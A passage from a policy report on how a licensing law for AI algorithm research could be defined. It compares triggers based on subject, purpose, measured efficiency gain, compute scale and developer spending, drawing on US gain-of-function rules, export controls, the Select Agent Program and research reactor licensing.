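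The order suspended federal funding for such research until a new policy was ready, and ended funding for it in "countries of concern" such as China. Violators could lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Officials could also treat a researcher's violation as the university's. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* replaced the 2024 definitions with the order's, and the agency stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function work.

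Tuberculosis research was among the first work affected, although the bacterium had not been on the 2012 list. In July 2025 Treatment Action Group (2025), an advocacy organisation for people with HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among more than 40 that NIH had suspended. NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension in a letter. Twelve of the tuberculosis awards came under the outcome about making an agent resistant to treatment. The group said that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to study how the bacterium already resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken it.

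The episode also gives some evidence of how consistently reviewers apply a definition. NIH's infectious disease institute drew up a list of projects that might qualify, and its staff then removed those they judged safe. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group cites a Washington Post report that he put nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies back on the list after agency experts had cleared them. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a post in which NIH accused the staff of "inappropriately" deciding which projects met the definition, when their task was to identify every project that might. NIH also called the pause temporary.

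The two sides were partly answering different questions, since the staff asked whether a project was dangerous and Memoli asked whether it could possibly fall under the order. This was not a controlled test of agreement between reviewers, but it shows that the number of affected projects can depend heavily on who reads the definition and how cautious they have been told to be. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) led a letter protesting that the suspended work already received close scrutiny and that stopping it would hold back treatments and diagnostics.

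### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The White House had ordered a replacement within 120 days, but it came almost eleven months late, on 28 July 2026. Its drafters describe it as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. It covers any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin that can harm any living thing.

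The policy creates two classes. Dangerous gain-of-function research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The government will not fund it. "Potential" research could lead to one of the same outcomes and consequences, and an agency may fund it only after an independent board reviews the plan to make sure it stays out of the prohibited class. The policy keeps the 2024 test of a "non-trivial likelihood" to explain when research has the potential for an outcome. It does not define "substantial risk", although a project's funding depends on whether its risk is substantial.

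The lead researcher makes the first judgement, and must state in writing, before applying for federal money, whether the project meets either definition. If it might, a panel of at least five experts at the institution helps to weigh the risks and benefits, and the national board should give its recommendation within 90 days. The board may also check up to 25% of the statements that a project meets neither definition. The penalties remain loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility, and they also apply to deliberately false statements.

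The policy also covers unexpected results, which would have mattered in the mousepox case. If a funded project unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of prohibited research, the researcher must stop at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The drafters also count an "information hazard", or harm from knowledge itself, among the possible consequences. This addresses the horsepox case more directly than any earlier policy did, at least for federally funded work. The drafters say that stopping private work will take further legislation.

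The table applies each definition to the three cases as if a US agency had funded them all. Several entries are debatable.

| Definition | Mousepox | Horsepox | Tuberculosis studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 | Yes, if reviewers foresaw the result | No | Some, possibly |
| 2012 policy | No, agent not listed | No, agent not listed | No, agent not listed |
| 2017 framework | No, does not infect people | Probably not | Probably not |
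| 2024 policy | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| 2025 order | Yes, once the result appeared | Yes, if it could have significant consequences | At least 22 awards suspended |
| 2026 policy | Yes, if experts saw a substantial risk, or once the result appeared | Yes, if it could have significant consequences | Depends on review |

The new system was not yet running in early October 2026. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) says it takes effect in mid-November, which is also the deadline for agencies to issue guidance to institutions. The 2025 suspensions stay in force until the agencies have issued that guidance and the review bodies exist.

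### Vague terms or outdated lists

Many scientists complain that they cannot tell what the current wording covers. Even some who want tighter rules fear that the wording will add to the confusion, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The tuberculosis suspensions lend some support to this complaint. Researchers who study drug resistance often have to work with resistant bacteria, and a cautious official can read "conferring resistance" to include much of what they do. A scientist may drop a useful project rather than risk five years without funding.

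Supporters of the policy reply that a precise list protects only against dangers its drafters already knew about. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomes the "potential" class for this reason. He argues in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that no number of lists can cover everything biology will produce, so somebody has to think about the uncertain cases. He also notes that most of the seven outcomes were already in the Fink report, so scientists have had two decades to get used to them.

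Both sides have good examples, horsepox for the supporters and tuberculosis for the critics. The supporters' argument justifies a flexible definition, but not leaving reviewers to interpret it alone. *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from the policy research institute RAND, recommends that agencies adopt a transparent decision framework with defined criteria, which human experts or AI systems could apply. Published examples of projects that do and do not qualify would also help. They would go out of date, as the agent list did, but outdated examples do less harm than an outdated list if the general definition still applies.

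### What carries over to algorithms

AI has no counterpart to the list of 15 agents. A new learning algorithm needs no rare or dangerous ingredient, and researchers can test it on ordinary chips and data. A regulator could list methods by name, but the list would lack the most important method until somebody invented it.

Biology's lists of outcomes are easier to adapt to AI. A rule could cover research that greatly reduces the training compute needed for a given capability, whatever method the researchers use. But AI researchers try to do this all the time, whereas few microbiologists set out to make a pathogen spread faster. An outcome list would therefore catch much ordinary AI work unless it had a further condition, like biology's requirement of significant consequences for society. The tuberculosis grants are a reason for caution about relying on that condition, because officials may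 suspend everything that matches an outcome before they consider the consequences.

The expert test would also be harder to apply to AI. Virologists assessing a modified virus can draw on decades of research on related viruses, but AI researchers have less evidence about a new algorithm because small experiments predict the results of large ones poorly. A board that applied the "non-trivial likelihood" standard strictly might have to flag many projects that would fail, and could still miss the one that succeeded.

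The duty to stop and report an unexpected result carries over best from biology to AI, because it does not require anyone to predict the result. An AI laboratory could be required to stop work and notify a regulator if a method turned out to need, say, a hundredth of the usual compute. This would help only if the researchers recognised the result and had not already shared the code.

Biology's regulators can intervene between the design of a biological agent and its creation, a chance that AI regulators would often lack. The U.S. Government policy generally does not cover purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new agents. It applies once a researcher proposes to make one in a laboratory. Work on an algorithm is entirely computational. The nearest equivalent to the laboratory stage is a large training run, and an algorithm efficient enough to be a concern might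 never need one.

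## How a licensable category of AI research could be defined

A licensing law needs a trigger, which is the condition that determines whether researchers must apply. Lawmakers could base it on the subject of the research, the researcher's purpose, a measured gain in efficiency, the scale of the experiment, or the developer's identity and spending.

To compare them, suppose three researchers at a start-up invent a new learning rule, the formula that adjusts the connections in a neural network as it learns. A standard small language model needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain test score. A model using the new rule needs a tenth as much, 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 chip could perform in about three hours. The team does not yet know whether the advantage would hold in larger models.

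### Subject matter

A rule based on subject matter might read: "No person may conduct research on learning algorithms for neural networks without a licence." A university or company could apply this rule before work started, because a project plan normally states its topic. The start-up would need a licence, but so would almost everyone else who studies how neural networks learn, including a student who adjusts a standard method for a course project.

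The US Commerce Department faced this difficulty when Congress told it, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, to control exports of emerging technologies essential to national security. Its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, began with *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), a request for comments on 14 broad categories. The AI category had eleven subfields, including neural networks (with "brain modelling" as an example), reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), language processing, and planning software for scheduling and game playing. Neurotechnology appeared separately, under biotechnology.

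These subfields cover most of AI. The Bureau meant to look for specific technologies within them rather than control them all, and it asked the public how to define those technologies. It also said it did not seek new powers over "fundamental research", which broadly means research that scientists intend to publish. A research licence could not keep that exemption, because advocates of licensing worry most about somebody publishing an efficient algorithm.

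The control that followed was extremely narrow. In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export one kind of image-analysis software anywhere except Canada. The software had to be specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a common design for recognising images, on geospatial imagery such as satellite pictures. It also had to meet four conditions:

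- it has a graphical interface in which the user marks objects, such as vehicles or houses;
- it adjusts the marked examples for scale, colour and rotation;
- it trains the network to detect the object from those examples;
- it finds the object in other images by matching rotational patterns.

An exporter could quickly check a product against these conditions. But a program that did the same job from a command line, without the graphical interface, would have met only three of them and needed no licence under this rule.

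The Bureau had used a temporary procedure dating from 2012, under which a control lasts one year unless officials extend it. Meanwhile, the United States asked the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, to adopt the same control. The group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), which extended the control for a second time. The control appears to have lapsed since then, because a June 2026 copy of the official list, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still gives 6 January 2023 as the end date and records no later extension.

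Officials could write four precise conditions because the software already existed. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) think it would be difficult to specify the characteristics of dangerous algorithms in advance. They add that a detailed attempt might reveal valuable secrets to foreign adversaries.

### The researcher's purpose

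Lawmakers could instead require a licence for research intended to make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Applicants would declare their purpose before starting, and a funder or review board could compare the declaration with the project plan. This would exempt most of the people whom a subject-matter rule would burden.

Whether the start-up needed a licence would depend on why its researchers did the work. They would need one if they had promised investors cheaper language models. But neuroscientists could discover the same learning rule while testing a theory of how connections between brain cells change, as could safety researchers looking for networks that are easier to understand, or engineers trying to make a phone keyboard learn without draining the battery. None of these other groups would need a licence, yet anyone who read their papers could use the rule to train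 a general-purpose model.

The trigger also gives companies a reason to relabel their work. A company could describe a project on cheaper training as a project on saving energy, and both descriptions might be true. Ball and Ramakrishnan's model wording for a different kind of law refers to an "express or foreseeable aim", which would let a board consider what a competent researcher would expect as well as the stated motive. That makes relabelling harder, but the board then has to predict the results of research, which reviewers in biology have often found difficult.

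Governments have already tried to control software knowledge through its connection with a harmful activity. In December 2013 the Wassenaar countries added controls related to "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defences to take data or change how programs run. The controls covered products specially designed to create, operate, deliver or communicate with such software, and the technology required to develop it. Supporters wanted to restrict commercial spyware such as FinFisher. But as Just Security explained, the wording did not clearly distinguish FinFisher from information about security flaws, or even from automatic software updaters.

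The problem became obvious when the United States tried to implement the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed to require a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It stated that the controls would cover unpublished, proprietary research on computer vulnerabilities, as well as products for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a network to find its weaknesses. A researcher who found a flaw and wanted to send the details privately to a foreign software company might have needed an export licence. The Bureau asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate security research and admitted that it did not know what the effects would be.

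Security researchers answered that it would. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* notes that the rule would have covered essential research tools, including proofs of concept, which are small programs that show a flaw is real. The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal after receiving many hostile comments, and in March 2016 the Commerce Secretary said the United States would try to have the controls removed.

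The Wassenaar countries kept the controls but narrowed them in December 2017. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who worked on the revision, told CyberScoop that researchers who disclose vulnerabilities or respond to security incidents would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to share their tools abroad. The United States issued its own controls in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) included an exception allowing exports to most destinations without an individual licence.

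The revised controls use purpose to decide who is exempt, which seems better than using it to decide who must apply. An AI law could similarly exempt safety research or neuroscience, but the exemption would be riskier than in computer security. A manufacturer can repair a software flaw after a researcher reports it, which makes the information less dangerous, but nobody can change the world's computers to stop a more efficient learning rule from working on them.

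### A measured efficiency gain

A rule aimed directly at efficiency might read: "A person must obtain a licence to continue, scale up or disclose research on any learning algorithm that reaches the reference score with one-fifth or less of the reference model's training compute." The efficiency gain is C_ref / C_new, where C_ref and C_new are the training compute that the reference model and the new method need to reach the same score. The start-up's gain is 10^20 / 10^19, or 10, which is above the threshold of 5, so it would need a licence, as would neuroscientists or keyboard engineers with the same result.

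Nobody could apply this rule before the first experiment. The three researchers may have tried forty learning rules that did not work, and they could not have known that the next one would. A regulator could ask applicants to predict their gains, but people who work on learning algorithms usually hope for an improvement, so their predictions would not identify the important projects. The licence can only control what happens after the discovery, when at least three people already know how the method works.

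The size of the gain also depends on choices the law would have to settle, such as the reference model. If ordinary methods improve threefold a year, they will be ten times more efficient than a fixed reference after about 2.1 years, or after one year if they improve tenfold a year. Regulators would have to update the reference regularly, or routine work would soon require a licence.

The definition must also specify which compute to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a training limit should include the operations used to generate synthetic data, and whether it should count failed runs twice when developers restart them. If the start-up had used another 5 × 10^19 FLOP to generate data for its model, including them would raise its total to 6 × 10^19 and reduce its gain to about 1.7, well below the fivefold trigger.

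A small experiment is also weak evidence about large models. Suppose the gain changes with the reference model's compute C according to G(C) = 10 × (C / 10^20)^b. The team has measured a gain of 10 at 10^20 FLOP but does not know b. If b is −0.25, the gain at 10^24 FLOP is 1, which means the method has no advantage at that scale. If b is 0.1, the gain there is about 25. Gundlach and colleagues found growth of this kind when they compared the transformer with its predecessor. The team could estimate b by training larger models, but that is the work a cautious regulator would most want to stop. A regulator could allow such tests under supervision, though its staff would then be helping to establish how useful the method is.

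Researchers could avoid the rule by dividing a tenfold gain into two separate changes, with gains of 4 and 2.5, and publishing each without a licence. They could also avoid measuring the gain. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applies only to models with dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to look for those properties. The start-up could likewise leave out the comparison with the standard model without breaking any rule, though reviewers of its paper might object.

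### The scale of the experiment

A rule requiring a person to obtain a licence before using more than 10^22 FLOP in total to test a new learning algorithm would be much easier to apply, because the developer can estimate the figure in advance and a company that rents out chips can check it. Scher and colleagues set the same limit for unapproved training runs.

The start-up's successful run used a thousandth of that amount, so the team would not need a licence. The inventors of the transformer would not have needed one either. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) gives the training compute of their larger translation model as 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a 400th of the limit. A limit of 10^19 FLOP would cover that model, but it would also cover anyone who trained an experimental model on a single H100 for more than about three hours.

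A scale trigger still has some value for discoveries that begin small, because a company will usually want a bigger test before it relies on a new method, and the regulator could examine the learning rule then. This would be early enough if the method became dangerous only above 10^22 FLOP, but not if Byrnes is right about how little compute a brain-like algorithm would need.

The words "in total" are meant to stop people from dividing one experiment into many small runs, but they create disputes over which runs belong together. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a harder version of this problem. A developer might use a model above the limit to discover a new architecture, then train another model with that architecture below the limit. They ask whether the second model should be covered because the first helped discover its architecture, and whether that should change if people contributed much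 of the idea. Such cases will become common as AI systems take over more research. A regulator would have to work out who or what contributed each part of an algorithm, and laboratories may keep poor records of this.

### The developer's identity or spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these technical questions by regulating large AI developers as organisations. Their illustrative wording would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Such research includes training advanced models on large and varied data to produce abilities comparable to or beyond human cognition. They leave open whether covered companies should only have to disclose information or should be supervised as strictly as nuclear power plants.

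Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this approach with bank regulation because they think advanced AI is more like banking than drugs. Financial products change quickly, and a bank's failures can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise much of the bank's activity. Drug regulators can concentrate on individual products because a medicine does not normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

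A company's accountants could apply the spending test before the year's research began. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are developing frontier AI, so the regulator would have a short list of companies to oversee. They suggest that these companies might have to disclose major decisions likely to increase capability substantially, including a new form of training or algorithmic design. If the three researchers worked for one of these companies, the regulator might learn about their rule before anyone used it in a large model.

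But they work for a start-up. If it spends $3 million a year, that is less than 1/300 of the limit, and it could publish the learning rule without telling anyone. This is partly intentional, because Ball and Ramakrishnan want to protect small companies from compliance costs and concentrate scarce government expertise on the largest developers. They acknowledge that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to this.

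A large developer might try to divide its spending among several companies so that each stayed below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this, such as the rules in banking law that treat companies under common control as a group. They also expect such manoeuvres to be easy to notice because there are so few developers at the frontier. Common-control rules would be less useful against a developer that bought research from independent start-ups, which it would not control.

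A spending trigger works better if finding a much better algorithm is expensive. If the search requires years of experiments on thousands of chips, most discoveries will happen in covered companies, and the law can exempt universities. If it mainly requires an insight into how the brain learns, a neuroscientist with a small grant is as likely to make the discovery as a covered company, and the trigger would miss the research that most worries supporters of licensing.

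### Combining the triggers

The table shows whether the sample rules would require a licence if different teams made the same discovery in the same small experiment.

| Trigger | Start-up seeking cheaper language models | Neuroscientists modelling the brain | Small company improving a phone keyboard | Developer spending over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Yes | Yes, if a brain model counts as a neural network | Yes | Yes |
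| Purpose | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Measured gain | Only after the result | Only after the result | Only after the result | Only after the result |
| Scale | No | No | No | No |
| Spending | No | No | No | Yes |

Only a trigger based on subject matter would cover nearly all of the four teams before they began, but it would also cover the largest number of harmless projects. Lawmakers could narrow it by requiring two conditions, for example that the research is on learning algorithms and is intended to improve general-purpose AI. Each added condition reduces the burden on ordinary science but gives developers another way to avoid the law.

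A more workable law would probably set different requirements at different stages. The largest developers, and anyone planning an experiment above 10^22 FLOP, would need permission in advance. Everyone else could start without permission but would have to stop and report any gain above a stated size, a rule borrowed from biology. This would burden universities far less than a general licence for research on learning algorithms. The start-up would be subject only to the reporting rule, so the regulator would depend on three people to measure their result properly and disclose it.

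### Rare targets and false alarms

Under any definition, officials or software would have to pick out the few important projects from a very large number of ordinary ones. Suppose researchers write 100,000 AI papers a year, of which 50 describe work that should require a licence. A screening test that correctly flags 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 45 papers correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Only about 4% of the flagged papers would describe work that should require a licence.

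The test finds 45 of the 50 licensable papers. It also flags 1% of the other 99,950, which is about 1,000 papers. Only about 4% of the roughly 1,045 flagged papers are therefore licensable. This share is low because licensable papers are so rare, even though a 1% error rate is very good for a judgement of this kind. For at least half of the flagged papers to be licensable, the test would have to flag fewer than 1 in 2,200 of the harmless ones.

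An agency could cope with the workload. If three experts spent a day on each flagged paper, the reviews would take about 3,100 working days a year, the work of roughly 14 full-time reviewers. The larger burden would fall on the researchers behind 1,000 harmless papers, who would have to wait for an answer and might lose credit to a competitor.

Suppose the experts correctly confirm 90% of the licensable papers they receive and clear 95% of the harmless ones. About 40 licensable papers and 50 harmless ones would still be flagged. Far fewer innocent authors would be affected, but the two stages together would now miss about 10 of the 50 licensable papers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the regulator fears. Catching the other 40 might still slow steady progress in efficiency, but if one of the missed papers contained a recipe for AGI on a few chips, that could defeat the purpose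 of the law.

The real error rates would probably be worse, because a licensing authority would have to judge proposals rather than papers describing finished results. The authority could count its test's false alarms by reviewing the flagged work, but it would struggle to count the dangerous projects the test missed, because it would learn about one only if someone later showed what the algorithm could do.

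## Permits tied to materials and facilities: select agents and nuclear reactors

A regulator that cannot reliably recognise a dangerous idea can instead control the things people need to put it into practice. The United States does this for dangerous microbes and nuclear reactors. A scientist needs government permission to keep Ebola virus or run a research reactor, but generally not to work on the theory of either. Both permit systems are more than twenty years old, so there is some evidence of how they work and how much they hinder research.

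### How the controls on pathogens began

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had training in microbiology and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a US supplier. He used a forged letterhead that presented his home as a laboratory. Police later found the vials, unopened, in his car's glove compartment. No law forbade him to own them, so he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Stephen Morse of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), who co-chaired the committee that designed the first controls, recounts the case in *Pathogen Security* (2015).

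Those controls, which took effect in 1997, required a laboratory to register if it shipped or received a listed agent, but not if it simply kept one. The gap became obvious in 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists and five people died. The FBI asked the CDC for a list of all laboratories that held anthrax, but the CDC could name only those that had sent or received it since 1997. Congress then passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that extended the controls to possession and use. An AI regulator that tracked only new sales of chips would have the same gap, because it would not know who held the chips already sold.

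### The steps of the Select Agent Program

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the programme together. It is based on a list of "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. The list had 42 entries in 1997 and 65 by 2015, among them Ebola virus, ricin and foot-and-mouth disease virus. Officials review it at least every two years. It is much longer than the 15-agent list in the 2012 policy on dual-use research, and it determines who may hold an agent rather than which results need review. For the most dangerous entries, known as Tier 1, laboratories must add protections such as three physical barriers and continuing checks on whether staff are suitable.

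An institution that wants to hold a select agent submits a form that describes the building, the agents, the planned work and the people who will have access. Inspectors visit before the Federal Select Agent Program issues a certificate. The certificate is in effect a licence, though the law calls this registration, because officials can refuse, suspend or revoke it. The programme's annual report for 2024 shows that approval can be slow, since one of the seven new institutions approved that year had applied in 2019.

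The certificate normally lasts three years and covers only the work it describes. A laboratory that wants to add a room, an agent or a line of research must apply for an amendment. Officials approved 960 amendments in 2024, of which 677 added or changed a research objective. A few kinds of experiment also need individual approval, including some that would make an agent resistant to drugs. The programme received two such requests in 2024 and approved both.

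Each person with access must pass an FBI records check, which is valid for three years. The law excludes several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs and people in the country unlawfully. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals, and the FBI identified 18 people whom the law excluded. Four appealed, without success. A records check cannot show whether someone will later misuse their access. The Justice Department concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory who had legitimate access to the bacteria. He died before any trial.

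Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024, and some inspections are unannounced. In 2025 laboratories waited an average of 19 business days for the final inspection report. Laboratories also need approval to transfer an agent, and the recipient must be registered. The programme approved 231 transfers in 2024.

Anyone who discovers a theft, loss or release must report it immediately. In 2024 the programme received no reports of theft, nine of loss and 273 of release. A "release" includes any exposure of a worker, such as a needle injury or a bite from an infected animal. Unregistered laboratories, which may unexpectedly find a select agent in a patient's sample, reported 190 of the releases. None of the 273 led to illness. The missing material was later found in one of the nine losses, and the institutions attributed the other eight to poor record-keeping.

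At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 approved people. Morse reports more than 400 facilities and 13,171 people in 2012, so the regulated community has shrunk considerably. The three institutions that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed select agents. The cost of compliance may have led others to withdraw over the years, but the totals cannot show whether it did.

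The low number of thefts is encouraging but weak evidence that the rules prevent theft, because nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without them. The register also contains only what people declare. In 2014 government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room near Washington, and officials later came across an unregistered laboratory in Reedley, California. Regulators have since proposed a separate form for reporting unexpected finds, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*. Many select agents also occur in nature, where a person with some training in microbiology could isolate them without contacting a registered laboratory.

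### Penalties and the Butler case

A person who knowingly holds a select agent without the required registration can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum is ten years for holding any biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. The government can also impose civil fines. Azizi Search's *Select Agent Program*, an encyclopaedia entry, cites 2015 testimony that officials had found 30 civil violations in 13 years and collected about $2.4 million, or around $80,000 per violation.

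The best-known prosecution is that of Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University. In January 2003 he told the university that 30 vials of plague bacteria had disappeared, and around 60 FBI agents came to investigate. Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later said that investigators had pressed him into signing it. Prosecutors charged him with 69 offences, including lying to the FBI, smuggling plague samples and tax fraud.

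The jury acquitted him of lying about the vials and of most of the charges involving plague, but convicted him on 47 counts. Three concerned a package of plague bacteria he had sent to Tanzania without the required export licence. Most of the rest concerned payments from drug companies for clinical trials, which prosecutors said he had kept from the university. In 2004 a judge sentenced him to two years in prison, and he lost his career.

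Butler therefore did not go to prison for breaking the select agent rules, which were still changing when he made his report. His case shows how far a criminal investigation can spread after a vial goes missing. Investigators examined his shipping, taxes and contracts, and found offences that had little to do with bioterrorism. Prosecutors had earlier charged Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, with possession itself. He had kept two vials of anthrax-infected cow tissue that he found while clearing out a freezer, and he avoided a trial by agreeing to community service.

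Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* described fear among prominent American bioscientists after the first prosecutions. In a later survey that Morse cites, many researchers still worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. An AI law that requires researchers to stop and report unexpected results would probably need to protect those who report promptly and honestly, because a researcher who expects a report to bring dozens of investigators has a good reason not to make one.

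### What the rules did to anthrax and Ebola research

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for signs that the new laws had harmed research. They compared papers published on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after 2002, counting papers and authors and recording which organisations wrote together. For comparison, they examined *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that can cause pneumonia and is not on the list. They also divided the number of papers on each organism by the US research money awarded for it. The first two columns of figures below are results from CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010), and the last column is calculated from them by division.

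| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7× |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3× |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5× |

Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so the rules cannot explain the whole increase for anthrax and Ebola. If the 1.5-fold rise for *Klebsiella* reflects a trend that affected all three organisms, dividing by it leaves an increase of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

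Even these smaller figures may exaggerate the effect of the rules. Dias and colleagues could not match grants to individual papers. The government also greatly increased its spending on biodefence after the anthrax letters, just as it tightened the rules. Comparison with *Klebsiella* research cannot show what that money would have produced without the rules. A sudden increase in funding often pays for new staff and equipment before it produces papers. Morse notes that the study did not consider what kind of research the money bought, although animal experiments in high-security laboratories cost far more than work with bacteria in a dish. The study therefore shows that select agent research became more expensive, but not how much of the increase came from the permits.

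Elizabeth Casman, who led the study of the rules' effects on research, told Grant for *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some researchers blamed the paperwork for doubling the length of their projects. Others had spent research money on guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, said she had waited about a month for access to its most secure area in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months to enter even the less secure laboratory where they would train. The Army had added its own rules to the national ones, so the national programme did not cause all of the delay.

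The effects on collaboration were mixed. Dias and colleagues found that more organisations took part in research on Ebola and anthrax after 2002 and worked together more. Research did not become concentrated in a few approved institutions, although they had expected it to. American scientists wrote more papers on Ebola with foreign colleagues, but fewer on anthrax where the work did not involve live, dangerous bacteria. Researchers who studied Ebola and anthrax also left the field more often than those who studied *Klebsiella*.

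Select agent research grew overall, with more papers and more new authors each year, but the government was paying for it to grow. A licence meant to slow down work on learning algorithms would presumably come without extra money, so this growth does not show that a research licence would be harmless in AI. In the survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate select agents, and they rated the security check on individuals as the most effective part of the system.

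### How a research reactor gets its licence

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests nuclear licensing as one model for approving AI systems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses about 30 operating research and test reactors in the United States, most of them at universities. They produce neutrons for experiments and teaching, and do not generate electricity. The smallest produce about five watts of heat and the largest 20 megawatts, compared with around 3,000 megawatts in a commercial power station.

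A university that wants to build a nuclear reactor first applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a construction permit. It submits a preliminary safety analysis, which describes the site and the design and estimates how much radiation people would receive in a severe accident. NRC staff check the calculations, ask for missing information and study the effects on the environment.

To run the reactor, the university needs an operating licence as well as the construction permit. The application for this licence must include a final safety analysis based on the completed design, emergency and security plans, and a set of operating limits, such as the maximum power. Operators need individual licences, which they get by passing a written examination and a practical test. Undergraduates can qualify, and at Reed College in Oregon they help run the reactor. NRC inspectors complete a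 full round of checks every year at reactors of two megawatts or more, and every two years at smaller ones.

The licence lets scientists carry out a new experiment without asking the NRC if it stays within the operating limits and does not create risks beyond those in the safety analysis. The university reviews such experiments itself. Congress also told the NRC to impose only the minimum regulation on research reactors that safety and national security require. A licence for an AI laboratory could work in the same way, with the regulator approving a range of experiments rather than each one. But this would require a safety analysis of what the permitted experiments could do, and nobody yet knows how to write one for new learning algorithms.

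Recent reviews of construction permits have taken about two years. Abilene Christian University in Texas applied in August 2022 to build a research reactor cooled by molten salt and received its permit in September 2024. The company Kairos Power waited about as long for permission to build a test reactor in Tennessee. Both then needed an operating licence.

The government has since tried to make the process faster. In January 2025 the NRC removed the expiry dates from most research reactor licences, which had usually lasted 20 years, and instead required operators to update their safety analyses every five years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications to build and operate new reactors within 18 months, and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. In a separate order, he told the Department of Energy to let companies build some test reactors outside the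 national laboratories under the department's own authority, without an NRC licence.

These reforms change how long officials take and which agency decides, but the same things need permission because a reactor remains easy to identify. Even a two-year review would be long for AI, because at Epoch AI's best-guess rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall a hundredfold in that time.

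### Research that needs no permit

Select agent laboratories need agents such as live Ebola virus, and reactors need nuclear fuel. An inspector can look for both materials. Laboratories keep inventories of their agents, and reactor operators count their fuel at least once a year. The government can compare these records with the record of each transfer.

Theoretical work involves no such material. A biologist need not register to study the genetic sequence of a select-agent virus or model how it enters a cell, and a physicist may design a reactor and simulate it on a computer without applying to the NRC. Some of this information is subject to export controls, and certain knowledge about nuclear weapons is legally secret as "Restricted Data", but neither permit system is meant to control ideas in general.

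Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material, which fuels a chain reaction, and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. On this comparison, reactor licensing is an incomplete precedent because it controls the equivalent of a large training run, whereas a licence for research on learning algorithms would control the equivalent of nuclear science. Mark and Scher would use secrecy rather than permits for the research itself. They also point out that scientists had openly published the basic physics of the atomic bomb over several decades, yet building a bomb still required an enormous industrial effort.

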